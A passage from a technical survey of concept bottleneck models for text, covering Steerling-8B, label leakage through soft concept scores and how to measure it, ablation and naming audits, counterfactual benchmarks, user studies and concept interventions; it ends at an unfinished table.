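This sum is the negative of the entropy, so it is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Training thus removes information about the concept from the unnamed units, so the final layer has to get it from the concept scores. The finished model does not use the classifier.

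Sun and colleagues tested the result by setting one concept score to 100 and the others to zero, then having the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to check whether the text belonged to the intended class, and they call the success rate steerability. The table also lists the rate expected if the intervention had no effect.

| Dataset | No effect | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
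|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp Polarity | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Sun and colleagues describe the results without adversarial training as close to random. That description fits SST2, but the concepts had some effect on the other datasets. Concept detection was almost equally accurate with and without adversarial training (94.4% and 94.2% on AG News). A unit can therefore detect sport reliably and still have little influence on the text the model generates.

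The fluency of the text changed little on three datasets, but on SST2 its perplexity nearly doubled, from 59 to 116. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text.

Adversarial training could still leave information about the concepts in the unnamed units, because the opposing classifier is linear and can't detect every form that information might take. Debot and Marra also point out that removing concept information from a residual path does not necessarily limit how much the prediction depends on that path. In a review classifier, a residual path with no information about food or service could still determine most labels from the price. Sun and colleagues did not test adversarial training on their classifiers, which have no residual path.

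### Steerling-8B

The largest test of a residual path comes from the company Guide Labs, which built concepts into a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B, and all the results below are the developer's own. Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens. It splits each hidden representation into three parts,

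h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 known concepts, which an automated system labelled in the training texts. The second, u, is a similar sum for about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third, ε, is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

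Because ε is defined as the difference, the three parts always add up to the full hidden representation. At test time, the final layer therefore receives everything an ordinary model's final layer would, and the prediction does not have to depend on the known concepts. Only training encourages the model to use them, by randomly switching off parts of the remainder, penalising wrong concept predictions, and discouraging overlap between the known and unknown parts.

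Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, known and unknown together, account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. If the known concepts contributed 0.5 to a logit, the unknown ones 3.0 and the remainder 0.5, the measure would be 87.5%, even though the known concepts supplied only 12.5% of the total. Removing the remainder from a smaller test model raised the measure to 100% by construction, but performance fell so much that Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

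To measure how much the concepts reduce performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without them across three orders of magnitude of compute. They found a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how performance improves with compute, and no sign that the reduction grows with scale. The size of the reduction is less clear. The loss fell faster with compute in the models with concepts, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the smallest models being at a disadvantage. The concept module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

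On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B's average score was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in their training data and methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the concepts. A late checkpoint from the first stage of training could not be steered reliably through its concepts, despite high concept contributions. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of steering during training.

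These results suggest that a large generative model can include a concept layer with only a modest loss of performance if it can also use unnamed parts. They don't show how accurate a text classifier would be with named concepts alone, and CT-CBM's loss of six points on medical abstracts is more relevant to that question. Steerling-8B also had more than a trillion tokens of labelled text to learn its concepts from, whereas CT-CBM's classifiers had a few thousand examples. And even if 33,000 concepts take little compute, they are far more than the dozen that someone could check before relying on a classifier.

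## When concept scores carry hidden information about the label

Suppose two diners praise a restaurant's food, but one waited an hour for it and left unhappy. A bottleneck has "good food" as its only concept, and its head multiplies the food score by ten and subtracts 7.5 to get the logit.

| Review | Food | Food score | Logit | Probability of "positive" | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy diner | Good | 0.91 | 1.6 | 0.83 | Positive |
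| Diner who waited | Good | 0.62 | −1.3 | 0.21 | Negative |

The food scores are 0.91 for the positive review and 0.62 for the negative one. Both are above 0.5, so the concept layer is right that the food was good in both reviews, and the head predicts both labels correctly. The explanation mentions only food, which was good both times, so it can't account for the different labels. The score also reflects the wait, and the head uses the difference between the two scores to predict the labels. An intervention exposes the problem. If someone confirms that the unhappy diner liked the food and raises the score to 0.91, the model's correct "negative" becomes a wrong "positive".

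*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft scores ĉ give about the label y beyond the hard values c:

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half of the reviews with good food are positive and the score reveals which ones, it leaks one bit for each of these reviews. This definition is strict. A score of 0.62 could also mean that the second diner praised the food less warmly. That is a fact about the food, but the formula counts it as leakage because a yes-or-no label doesn't record it.

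### Why training rewards leakage

Joint training minimises the label penalty plus λ times the concept penalty. With cross-entropy for both, the scores in the table have a total concept penalty of 0.57 and a total label penalty of 0.42. If both reviews scored 0.91, the concept penalty would fall to 0.19. But the head would then receive the same input for both reviews, so its best prediction would be 50% for each, and the label penalty would rise to 1.39. Leakage therefore lowers the overall loss whenever λ is below about 2.5.

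A larger λ may only narrow the gap between the scores. With a weight of 290 and a suitable bias, scores of 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same two logits as the wider gap. λ would have to exceed 87 to remove the benefit of doing this. A penalty on large weights makes such small gaps harder to exploit.

Leakage can make it look as if a concept bottleneck loses no accuracy. In a toy experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, the label is positive when at least two of three independent conditions hold. Knowing only two of the conditions allows at most 75% accuracy, because the two disagree in half of the cases and the third then decides the label. A jointly trained bottleneck with just those two concepts exceeded 90%. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. Any excess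 is clear evidence of leakage, but a model without one may still leak if errors in its concept scores cancel out the gain.

Leakage can occur even with sequential training, which keeps the label out of the concept layer's objective. The same paper describes a concept layer with the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", trained on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were always absent, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. The soft scores still allowed 69% accuracy on this task, compared with 50% for guessing, because they varied with the shape of the digit.

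### The minimal bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept penalty rewards a score zⱼ for predicting its concept cⱼ, but nothing discourages zⱼ from encoding other things as well. In the worst case, it could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. A true bottleneck would require that, for anyone who already knows cⱼ, the score gives no further information about the input x:

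I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0.

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To approach this condition, Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the usual two. For each training example, their minimal bottleneck maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ).

The first term rewards correct label predictions, and the second rewards correct concept predictions. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the score's distribution given the whole input with its distribution given only the concept's value. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficients β and γ set the weights of the terms.

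For a yes-or-no concept, each score is a mean μⱼ(x) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target for the mean is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the divergence is half the squared distance between the mean and its target. The food scores of 0.62 and 0.91 correspond to means of 0.49 and 2.31 before the logistic function. Their penalties are 3.15 and 0.24, and both reach zero only if both reviews move to 3, where the head can't distinguish them. The noise also prevents the head from using huge weights to exploit tiny gaps between means.

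Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on images. They left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond the reduction from the listed concepts. In the table, "hidden information" means this additional reduction, and all results are in per cent. "Weak" and "strong" refer to γ.

| Images | Hidden information: ordinary | Weak | Strong | Label accuracy: ordinary | Weak | Strong |
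|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, the listed concepts carry little information about the label, and models that predict from hard concept values reach only 24% and 30% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy must therefore come mostly from leakage. The method is much less effective on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it removes hardly any of the hidden information.

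The measure can also miss leakage. For the coloured shapes, the label is the shape, and the hidden information is about the colours of the floor and wall. With a weak penalty, little colour information remained, but accuracy was still 100%, so the scores must have encoded the shape.

Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds with the strong penalty. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's error, but the minimal bottleneck with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower label accuracy is not a defect if it means the model relies less on hidden information. Using the method on text would require accurate concept labels, because the penalty pulls each score towards its label even when the label is wrong.

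### Measuring two kinds of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, propose two measures. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept gives about the label compared with the concept's true value:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y) ).

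Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and someone who knows whether the food was good can predict the label correctly 80% of the time. Using the food score instead raises this to 90%. If errors are equally common in both directions, the true food value gives 0.28 bits about the label and the score gives 0.53 bits, so CTL is 0.25.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

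ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) ).

The measure for pairs of concepts is positive if, for example, the food and service scores are more closely related than food and service really are. Averaging each measure over concepts or pairs gives a single value for the whole model.

These measures can detect problems that accuracy does not show. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on one synthetic image dataset with different values of λ, and both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, one model remained accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the second model. Across eight test settings, the loss of accuracy after such corrections correlated with CTL at 0.49 to 0.84 and with ICL at 0.41 to 0.86. These settings covered images and a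 small synthetic table of numbers, but no text.

The experiments point to four causes:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage is high when λ is low. It falls as λ rises but does not reach zero, and a very large λ can interfere with learning the label or even increase leakage again.
- **Scores that are richer than the labels.** For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded scores leak more than probabilities.
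- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A head that is too simple.** Making the label depend on interactions that a linear head couldn't represent increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

The last cause complicates the case for linear heads. In the earlier example, a weighted sum of praise and sarcasm can't produce the right label, so training can reduce the label error by encoding their combination in one of the scores. The head's arithmetic stays easy to read, but that score no longer measures only the concept it is named after.

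Parisini and colleagues recommend fitting several heads to the true concept values before training a bottleneck, starting with a linear one. If only a more flexible head predicts well, the concepts are sufficient but a linear head is too simple. If no head predicts well, the concept list is incomplete, and the next step should be to add concepts or consider whether the task suits a bottleneck. They also advise using scores no richer than the concept labels, using CTL and ICL to help choose λ, and training an ordinary classifier for comparison.

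A model can respond well to interventions despite leakage. This can happen in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector that may contain a lot of information about the label. Parisini and colleagues note that one such model classified birds about equally well after losing 90% of its concepts. LICEM uses embeddings on text, so it may have the same weakness, although Parisini and colleagues did not test it.

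CTL and ICL can also mislead, because a model that bypasses its concepts can score low on both. Skirzyński and colleagues found that a design called ECBM had almost no leakage by either measure (0.0017 and 0.0000), but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Both measures also require true concept values, which CEBaB could supply for text. CEBaB would also allow a simpler check from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), which fits one linear classifier to the true concept values and another to the predicted scores, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. If the predicted scores are better at predicting the label, they leak information about it.

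### CB-LLM's label-dependent targets

In CB-LLM, the targets for the concept layer contain label information. The correction step sets a review's targets to zero for concepts that belong to other classes, so the nonzero targets identify the review's class.

Sun and colleagues evaluated accuracy, efficiency and faithfulness but not leakage, so the consequences described here are inferred from the correction formula. The concept layer trains separately from the head but still learns from the class label, so it has to predict the class of a new text to reproduce the targets. This also changes what the scores mean. For example, "generous portion sizes" is a concept from the positive class, so its unit learns to stay at zero when a negative review praises the portions. The unit's target is therefore closer to "generous portions in a positive review". High accuracy is then weak evidence that the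 named concepts are enough to determine the label.

One of Sun and colleagues' results fits this interpretation. When they used GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa, switching to a sparse head lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points without the correction, but by at most 0.02 points with it. This would be expected if many corrected scores carry the same class information, because the head could then drop most of them. But more accurate concept scores could have a similar effect.

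Despite this formula, CB-LLM's test accuracy is genuine, because the model never receives the label of a new text. The scores can also still be meaningful, since the targets vary with similarity within a class and some of the zeros correct real mistakes. The trained layer doesn't reproduce the pattern in the targets perfectly either. In one example, a review that the model classified as negative still activated "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes".

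*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) takes a more favourable view of a similar design for images, which also uses the class label to choose concept targets. The paper concedes that this "fuses" concept prediction and label prediction to some extent, but argues that leakage still falls because a fixed table determines which concepts can count towards each class. The table stops irrelevant concepts from influencing the prediction, but the targets still depend on the label.

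*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that could settle the matter. The concept labels are shuffled among the images and the model is retrained. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. LF-CBM, the image model from which CB-LLM takes its similarity function, leaked strongly in this test. For CB-LLM, one could shuffle the similarity scores among the texts and then apply the correction with each text's own label. The formula suggests that accuracy would stay high, because the corrected targets would still reveal the class.

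### What the remedies cost

Hard concept values remove the gap between 0.62 and 0.91, so both diners' reviews would get the same label. The model would then be wrong about one of them, as it should be if its only information is about the food. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, a design that passes hard values to the head was 2 points less accurate than an ordinary bottleneck on birds, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 76 on MPI3D. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how much the ordinary model relied on leakage.

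Even hard values can carry unintended information if there are enough of them. In another experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls*, 100 random yes-or-no concepts could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time, and their soft versions reached 92%. Hard values would not solve CB-LLM's problem either, because the pattern of zero and nonzero targets already identifies the class.

Saralajew and colleagues compare linear classifiers fitted to continuous scores with ones fitted to rounded scores. This check is useful for text because it doesn't require concept labels. A large gap between the two classifiers suggests leakage, though rounding also discards legitimate differences of degree.

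Another remedy limits how many concepts the head can use. *VLG-CBM* proposes a measure called the number of effective concepts, the average number of nonzero weights per class, and compares image models with it set to five. Under that limit, its model beat earlier ones by 4 to 51 points, so some of the earlier models evidently depended on having many concepts. A limit works best when many scores each leak a little information about the label, but it doesn't protect against a concept that leaks a lot. In a two-class task such as SST2, a single score that encodes the label is enough to predict it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) found that sparser heads reduce the accuracy obtainable from random concepts but can't prevent a class from using another class's concepts.

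A residual path can carry the missing information outside the concept scores, but training may not produce a model that uses it this way. In the toy experiment with three conditions, an added free unit did not reliably represent the missing condition, and the two named scores still contained information about it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. The proposed method adds a label penalty computed with every named concept set to its true value. This trains the head to use the named concepts properly while unnamed units supply the missing information. On bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts, a model with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. It also improved when people corrected its concepts. On average,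 4.3 of the model's five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, about the same agreement as between two independent models trained from different starting points.

These results show that a model can use extra information and still respond sensibly to its named concepts. But the additional 26 points of accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts don't describe, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, so a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than a partial explanation of an inaccurate one. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to make corrections, but less suitable for someone who must justify each decision by the named concepts alone.

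## Testing whether the concepts explain the prediction

When a classifier labels a review negative and gives "slow service" as the main reason, the head may barely use the service score, or the score may respond to something other than service. Even an accurate explanation may not help anyone judge the review. Researchers test for these failures by removing concepts from the prediction, comparing each score with the concept it is named after, and checking whether the explanations help people with a task.

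### Removing concepts from the prediction

An ablation sets chosen concept scores to zero and recomputes the prediction. Ranjbar and colleagues compare targeted ablation, which zeroes the ten scores that most support a label (ten for each label if a text has several), with random ablation, which zeroes the same number of scores chosen at random. The ablation gap is the difference between how much the two ablations lower the label's probability.

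On GoEmotions, targeted ablation lowered the label's probability by 0.283 on average, and random ablation lowered it by 0.001. For the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though. XD", targeted ablation lowered the probability of "amusement" from 0.869 to 0.113. For the main toxicity label, the gap between targeted and random ablation was 0.344. In the missing-verb task, targeted ablation changed the predicted word 36% of the time, compared with 3% for random ablation.

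The support scores evidently identify dimensions that matter, but random ablation is a weak baseline. The GoEmotions model has 672 dimensions, so ten random ones include, on average, only 0.15 of the ten strongest, and most of the other dimensions contribute little to any one prediction. A stricter comparison would remove random dimensions that are about as active as the targeted ones.

The next table shows results for AG News. Redundancy is the average absolute correlation between dimensions, and the last column gives the share of activation in the ten most active dimensions.

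| Model | Ablation gap | Redundancy | Top-ten share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, task loss only | 0.049 | 0.453 | 10% |
| Adapters with concept losses | 0.395 | 0.204 | 50% |
| Adapters with concept losses, fine-tuned encoder | 0.426 | 0.178 | 46% |
| CB-LLM | 0.309 | 0.275 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 0.830 | 0.671 | 99.8% |

The adapters trained on the task loss alone are a control for the concept losses. Their ablation gap is only 0.049. The head must be using their dimensions, since it has no other input, but no ten dimensions matter much. For example, if a logit of 3 comes from ten concepts that contribute 0.3 each, removing them lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50. If the same logit comes from 300 concepts that contribute 0.01 each, removing ten leaves the probability at about 0.95. The ablation gap therefore depends on how concentrated the evidence is as well as on whether the head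 uses it.

### Why a large gap does not make a concept understandable

HI-Concept has by far the largest gap, but its dimensions are also the most redundant. Ten of them account for nearly all the activation, so removing the ten strongest probably leaves almost nothing to predict from. The drop would be just as large if all ten responded to the same mixture of cues. Even a single unit that encoded the class label would produce a huge gap, regardless of which concept it was named after.

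GoEmotions provides more direct evidence. The control has a larger gap than the adapters with concept losses (0.368 compared with 0.282), although its dimensions are more redundant and its activation is more spread out. The penalty on large concept values seems to cause the difference. In a separate set of runs, removing only that penalty raised the gap from 0.287 to 0.324, about the same as removing all the concept losses (0.323). Removing any one of the other penalties left the gap between 0.277 and 0.286. The penalty on large values is meant to shorten explanations, and it probably reduces the gap by keeping even the strongest concept values small.

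Ranjbar and colleagues state that a gap shows reliance on the selected dimensions, but not that they are clean concepts. Comparing gaps across datasets is also risky, because the same change in the logit can have different effects on the probability, depending on its starting value. Lowering a logit from 6 to 4 reduces the probability by less than 0.02, whereas lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it by 0.46.

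A small drop can also mislead when several concepts are each enough for the prediction, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. If a head rejects a review when either the food or the service is bad, and both are bad, correcting one does not change the prediction, so the test must correct both to show that the head uses them.

### Checking scores against their names

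Where a dataset has concept labels, researchers can measure how well the concept scores match them, as Bhan and colleagues did with F1 for CT-CBM. They can then use leakage measures to check whether the scores also contain information beyond the concepts. CB-LLM has no human concept labels, so Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge its concepts.

In one task, workers saw a concept's name with the five texts that activated it most, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the name matched the texts. Three workers rated each of the five most strongly activated concepts in each of four datasets, giving 60 ratings per model. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the baseline 2.75.

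| Dataset | CB-LLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp Polarity | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia | 4.13 | 2.13 |

The paper is unclear about what the baseline was. The main text describes it as a bottleneck trained on concept labels from Llama 3, but the appendix describes a baseline that picks texts and concepts at random. A sample survey question supports the appendix's version, because it explains a "negative" prediction partly by "excellent odor removal" and "competitive interest rates". If the baseline was random, the ratings show only that CB-LLM's names fit better than chance on three datasets and no better than chance on SST2, where the two tied.

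In the other task, workers compared two explanations of the same prediction, each listing the five concepts that contributed most. The task used five texts per dataset, again with three workers for each. Workers preferred CB-LLM's explanation about half of the time and the baseline's less than a third of the time.

Sun and colleagues call these tests of faithfulness, but the workers could judge only whether an explanation looked reasonable. With a linear head, it is uncertain whether the names describe the scores, and looking at the strongest concepts and the texts that score highest on them gives a favourable picture of how well the names fit. Ordinary explanations can be much odder. For an enthusiastic review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the top five concepts included "engaging podcasts", "quick and easy setup" and "thorough examinations". None of these is in the review, but all are typical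 of positive reviews, which fits the earlier argument that CB-LLM's targets push its units towards the class label.

The dimensions of a Gated Concept Adapter get their names after training, so Ranjbar and colleagues audited the names separately. They sampled 100 dimensions from each of three models, for GoEmotions, AG News and toxicity. An automated auditor saw each name with the word sequences and example texts behind it, but no class labels. It rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. To pass the strict test, a name needed at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity. The auditor judged each name three times and had to accept it at least twice.

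Of the names, 65% passed, with 68% for AG News and 62% for toxicity. A looser standard raised the total to 71.3%. One failed name was "Rock Beats", for a dimension whose main evidence was words of welcome, support and thanks. The phrase about rock, paper and scissors came from texts that pushed the dimension the other way. Another name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", although the main evidence was crude sexual language. That name could easily mislead someone checking a toxicity classifier for bias.

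Even the 65% may be too high, because the auditor, like the model that chose the names, had no new texts to test them on. Agreement among the three passes was also only moderate for toxicity (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Ranjbar and colleagues did not use human auditors.

### Comparing estimated effects with measured ones

An ablation changes a score inside the model, whereas CEBaB's edited reviews change the text itself. If f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original review and x′ is the same review with better service, the measured effect is

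f(x′) − f(x).

Abraham and colleagues compute the distance between this effect and an explanation method's estimate of it, then average over many pairs of reviews.

They use three distances because an estimate can be wrong in direction, size or both. Suppose the edit raises the probability of "positive" by 0.3 and lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.3. An estimate of +0.1 and −0.1 has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but it is too small. An estimate of −0.3 and +0.3 has the right size but the opposite direction. The straight-line distance penalises both errors.

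The table shows how many stars the rating rises on average when a review changes from negative to positive about one aspect.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An explanation that agrees with common sense about restaurants could be wrong about BERT, because service affects BERT's predictions more than it affected the human raters' scores. A faithful explanation of BERT should put the effect of service near 1.42 stars, even though 0.98 is closer to the truth about the reviews.

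The simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired aspect labels, was the best method overall at estimating both direction and size. A method that removes a concept from the hidden representation tied with it on direction. ConceptSHAP and a method based on concept directions did worse, but the comparison favoured the baseline because, unlike those two methods, it was given predicted labels for all four aspects and information about which change the editor had made.

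A language model can also write the edited review, and the classifier's output on the new text serves as the estimate. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) tests this on CEBaB, averaging the error over 24 changes (six for each aspect). These estimates had lower error than those from matching similar reviews, but matching does better on a newer benchmark.

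In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that CEBaB has short texts and only four concepts, and that a human edit only approximates the review the diner would have written. They instead use an explicit causal model to set the values of at least eight concepts, which GPT-4o turns into a nurse's interview, a medical forum post or a job applicant's statement. To change a concept, they update everything that depends on it and generate the text again with the same persona and template. In the applicants' statements, for example, changing gender can also change education and work experience, so the measured effect includes these indirect effects.

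The best method uses an encoder fine-tuned for the task to find a similar text with the desired concept value. Averaged over five classifiers and three datasets, its error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time. Edits by a language model had an error of 0.55 and ordered the effects correctly 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors. But their own texts are synthetic, so it is unclear which ranking of the methods would hold for real applications or medical posts.

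Neither benchmark study tested a concept bottleneck, but CEBaB would suit one well. In the restaurant example, raising the service score from 0.2 to 0.9 increased the probability of "positive" from 0.63 to 0.83. Suppose that for the edited review, the concept layer gives service 0.9 but also lowers food from 0.9 to 0.8, although the text about the food is unchanged. The probability would then be 0.80, a rise of 0.17 instead of the 0.20 expected from the intervention. The head's arithmetic is exact in both cases, so the difference comes from the concept layer, which doesn't score food and service independently.

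### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis used many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. The experiment used a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from movie reviews. Some directions in the model's hidden representations still correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove such weak correlations, since 200 tests of unrelated quantities produce about ten false positives at that level. But a probe trained on the hidden representations also predicted sentiment better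 than chance. That result is harder to dismiss, because a random network can preserve information about which words a text contains, and a trained probe can learn which of those words indicate praise.

The recommended control is to run the same analysis on the same architecture with randomised weights. For a concept bottleneck, this would mean randomising the encoder and keeping it fixed, then training the concept layer and head as before and repeating the ablations, the naming and the ratings. If auditors accepted 60% of the names from the random encoder, the 65% for Gated Concept Adapters would be weak evidence of what the trained encoder had learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for random directions in BERT suggest this could happen.

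Twenty randomised networks are enough for a simple significance test. If the trained model scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Shuffling the labels instead tests whether the method would find concepts even if the texts had no relation to the classes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all beat a random network. For example, the mixtures "food plus service" and "food minus service" would pass as easily as the separate concepts "food" and "service".

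### Whether concepts help people decide

The user studies of HI-Concept and ECO-Concept tested whether people could predict a classifier's output. But someone who uses a classifier at work usually wants to make a better decision, which may require noticing when the classifier is wrong. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of whether these models help people make decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species.

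Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Participants worked without help, with the predicted label, with the label and six concepts, or with the label and six concepts they could change to see a new prediction. For the emails, the concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". The table shows the participants' accuracy in per cent.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
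|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People did better with concepts than with no support in both studies, but the advantage of concepts over the label alone was not statistically significant in either. Someone who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%, so people with concepts did only two or three points better than the model alone.

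The clearest benefit on the emails came when the model was wrong. Participants who could see the concepts but not change them were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the label. A bottleneck should help in this way, because a visibly wrong concept is a reason to doubt the label.

Participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones (22% against 9% on the emails, and 33% against 5% on the birds). Changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy only on the birds (88% with changes, 79% without). About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy with editable concepts on the birds to 86%, and the improvement over the label alone was barely significant (p = 0.049). This result may reflect that people who try the controls are more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains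 the whole result, because excluding the same group made no difference on the emails. That only partly answers the concern, since care may help more when the concepts are easy to see.

Concepts did not increase trust in the model. In both studies, participants who had changed concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a human novice, compared with participants who had only the label. Lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong on one item in five.

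Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people interact with them. The two studies differ in all three conditions, and one uses text while the other uses images, so comparing them can't show which condition matters most. Six concepts are also few enough to check one by one, so the study doesn't show whether people would do as well with a model like CB-LLM, whose five strongest concepts for a review come from a list of 248.

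## Editing concepts to correct or audit a classifier

Users can often fix a fault in a bottleneck's concepts without retraining the encoder. With a linear head, the logit is b + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ, so they can change either the concept scores cⱼ or their weights wⱼ. The table lists three kinds of edit.

| Edit | Change | Texts affected | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a score | cⱼ gets a new value | One | The correct value |
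| Removing a concept | wⱼ becomes 0 | All | A reason to ignore the concept |
| Reweighting | Each wⱼ becomes gⱼwⱼ | All | Examples of the desired behaviour |

In the restaurant example, correcting the service score raised the logit from 0.55 to 1.60. Halving the weight of service instead would lower the logit to 0.40, and removing the concept would lower it to 0.25.

Ignoring bad service makes the prediction less positive because zero means "bad" on this scale, so removal treats every restaurant as if its service were terrible. Making service neutral also requires adding its average contribution to the constant. If the average service score is 0.6, this adds 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and brings the logit to 1.15. Removal doesn't need this adjustment on a scale where zero means that a concept is absent.

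### Correcting one text at a time

Tan and colleagues tested corrections, or interventions, on the restaurant reviews they had used for C3M. They replaced predicted concept scores with values matching the concept labels and recomputed the star rating. With both BERT and GPT-2, accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts. Random replacements lowered accuracy, though only slightly when they affected two concepts. Training with mixup reduced the loss, which is useful because people sometimes change concept values that were already right, as some participants did in the email study.

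One example is a bakery review that praises the bread and the prices but warns of a huge line at weekend lunchtimes. The model predicted five stars instead of four, and scored both "waiting time" and "waiting area" as unknown. ChatGPT had labelled waiting time negative and waiting area positive, and substituting these labels changed the prediction to four. A human checker agreed about the waiting time but marked the waiting area as unknown, and the human's labels also produced four stars. The model had therefore been right about the waiting area, and ChatGPT's label introduced an error. ChatGPT made many of the concept labels in this dataset, so some of the other corrections probably introduced errors too.

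Bhan and colleagues give exact figures for CT-CBM with BERT, as accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No corrections | One per text | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
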